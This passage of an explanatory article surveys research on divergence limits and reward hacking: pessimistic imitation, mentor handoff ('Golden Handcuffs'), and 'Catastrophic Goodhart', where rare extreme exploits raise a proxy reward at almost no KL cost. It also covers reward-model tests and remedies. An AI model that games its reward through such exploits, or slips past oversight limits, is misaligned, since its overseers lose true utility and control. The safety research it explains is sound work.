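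The theory does limit those requests, because the cube of the probability of asking for help, summed over all steps, is finite. A probability that falls as t^(−0.34), where t is the number of steps so far, satisfies this condition and still produces about 14,000 requests in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues also point out that nobody has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. Developers could approximate it with several separately trained models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same plausible behaviour. They also expect the method to hold back an agent that could outperform people.

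Commenters on the forum LessWrong pressed this last point in response to Cohen and colleagues' paper. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can often judge a result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they wouldn't have thought of the steps towards it. A third suggested penalising divergence in a summary of the agent's behaviour as well as token by token, but said this would require testing whether strange behaviour also produces strange summaries.

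*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a later proposal that does not use a divergence limit. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a very large negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

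Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also prove that it won't cause an event that a sufficiently short program can recognise unless a mentor has already caused such an event. This removes the opportunity that a KL-limited agent could wait for. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that take a long program to recognise, and the proof again relies on an ideal predictor that no computer can run.

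### Huge scores from tiny changes

A perfect model of the human would solve the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe, but a KL limit can still fail, depending on how often the reward contains extremely large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by writing the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

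A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, suppose the error in the reward for the reference policy's responses exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. The average error is then 1.5. Suppose a new policy produces responses whose error exceeds a high cut-off t with probability 10/t. Among the responses above the cut-off, and among those below it, the new policy keeps the same proportions as the reference policy.

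| Cut-off | Reference policy exceeds it | New policy exceeds it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL(new \|\| reference) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 time in a million | 1 in 10 | about 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 time in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The gain stays the same because the extreme responses become rarer in proportion to their scores. The KL divergence shrinks because it multiplies their probability, which falls quickly, by a log ratio that grows slowly. The gain can also be as large as we like. A policy that scores above a cut-off of a billion on one response in a million gains about 1,500, with a KL divergence of only 0.00005 nats.

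If the responses with extreme errors are otherwise average, the user gains nothing from the higher proxy reward. Even if they are not average, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can move her average true utility by at most 0.024 standard deviations in either direction when that utility follows a bell curve. "Catastrophic" here means that the proxy reward is enormous with essentially no gain in utility, and doesn't imply serious harm. But if the user's losses are heavy-tailed too, the same construction can be applied to them, and a tiny divergence can produce an enormous average loss.

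Neither a stronger penalty nor a KL budget solves the problem. However large the penalty per nat, a policy's proxy reward can exceed its total penalty without limit, so no policy is best. Under a KL budget, Kwa and colleagues expect an agent at its limit to keep raising its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, while the quality of its ordinary responses drifts back towards that of the reference policy.

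Exploits with so little divergence are impossible when the errors have light tails. If the errors in the example followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats. When the error and the true utility are independent and both follow bell curves, the penalised optimum also raises true utility. Its multiplier, exp(reward/β), is the product of one factor for true utility and one for the error, so the average of each rises by its own variance divided by β. If the variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with independent light-tailed errors and no upper limit on utility, true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

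### What tests of reward models found

To find out which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The distributions of the Pythia model's scores and of Starling's scores for the Llama text both looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

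Random samples reveal little about extremely rare responses, so they also searched for sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one they found was useless as an exploit, because its probability under the Llama model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, the policy could instead use only the best one in every 600,000 or so ordinary responses, which would raise the reward much more.

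These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but they don't prove it. The tests measured total scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Both models are also small by today's standards. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite number of possible inputs has a highest score and can't be heavy-tailed, so what matters in practice is how extreme its scores get.

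If errors are light-tailed, the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true utility. Suppose true utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy makes large errors only on responses whose true utility is within 1 of the average. A response with an extremely high proxy score is then almost always one of these. However high a proxy score we require, the average true utility of the responses that reach it stays below about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out as 1.) This happens even though the errors average zero at every level of true utility.

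### Changing the divergence or the reward

In the last column of the earlier table, the new policy's chi-squared divergence grows from ten thousand to a hundred million as its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore blocks these exploits when the error has a finite variance, which is another argument for the chi-squared occupancy penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying KL to occupancy measures would not help.

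*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) takes a similar approach with the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case and also includes the logarithm of one plus chi-squared. Under a fixed Rényi limit, the proxy reward can't grow without bound if its tail is "sub-Weibull", a condition that allows some heavy tails but excludes power laws such as the 1/x³ in our example. Even then, the limit doesn't guarantee that the user is better off.

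A developer can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This works when extreme scores are mistakes but not when they are real. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer an enormous profit to one that just reaches the cap.

*Pessimistic reward models* address errors in the reward itself. Ordinary reward models can overrate responses unlike those in their training data, and an agent then learns to produce such responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes further training that makes a reward model score these responses cautiously. It reports that, without any KL penalty, policies trained on the pessimistic reward resisted reward hacking, while those trained on the ordinary reward did not.

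If this result holds more widely, developers could let an agent move far from its reference policy when the new behaviour is really better. But they would depend on the reward model giving cautious scores to every response the agent can find, including those nobody thought to test.
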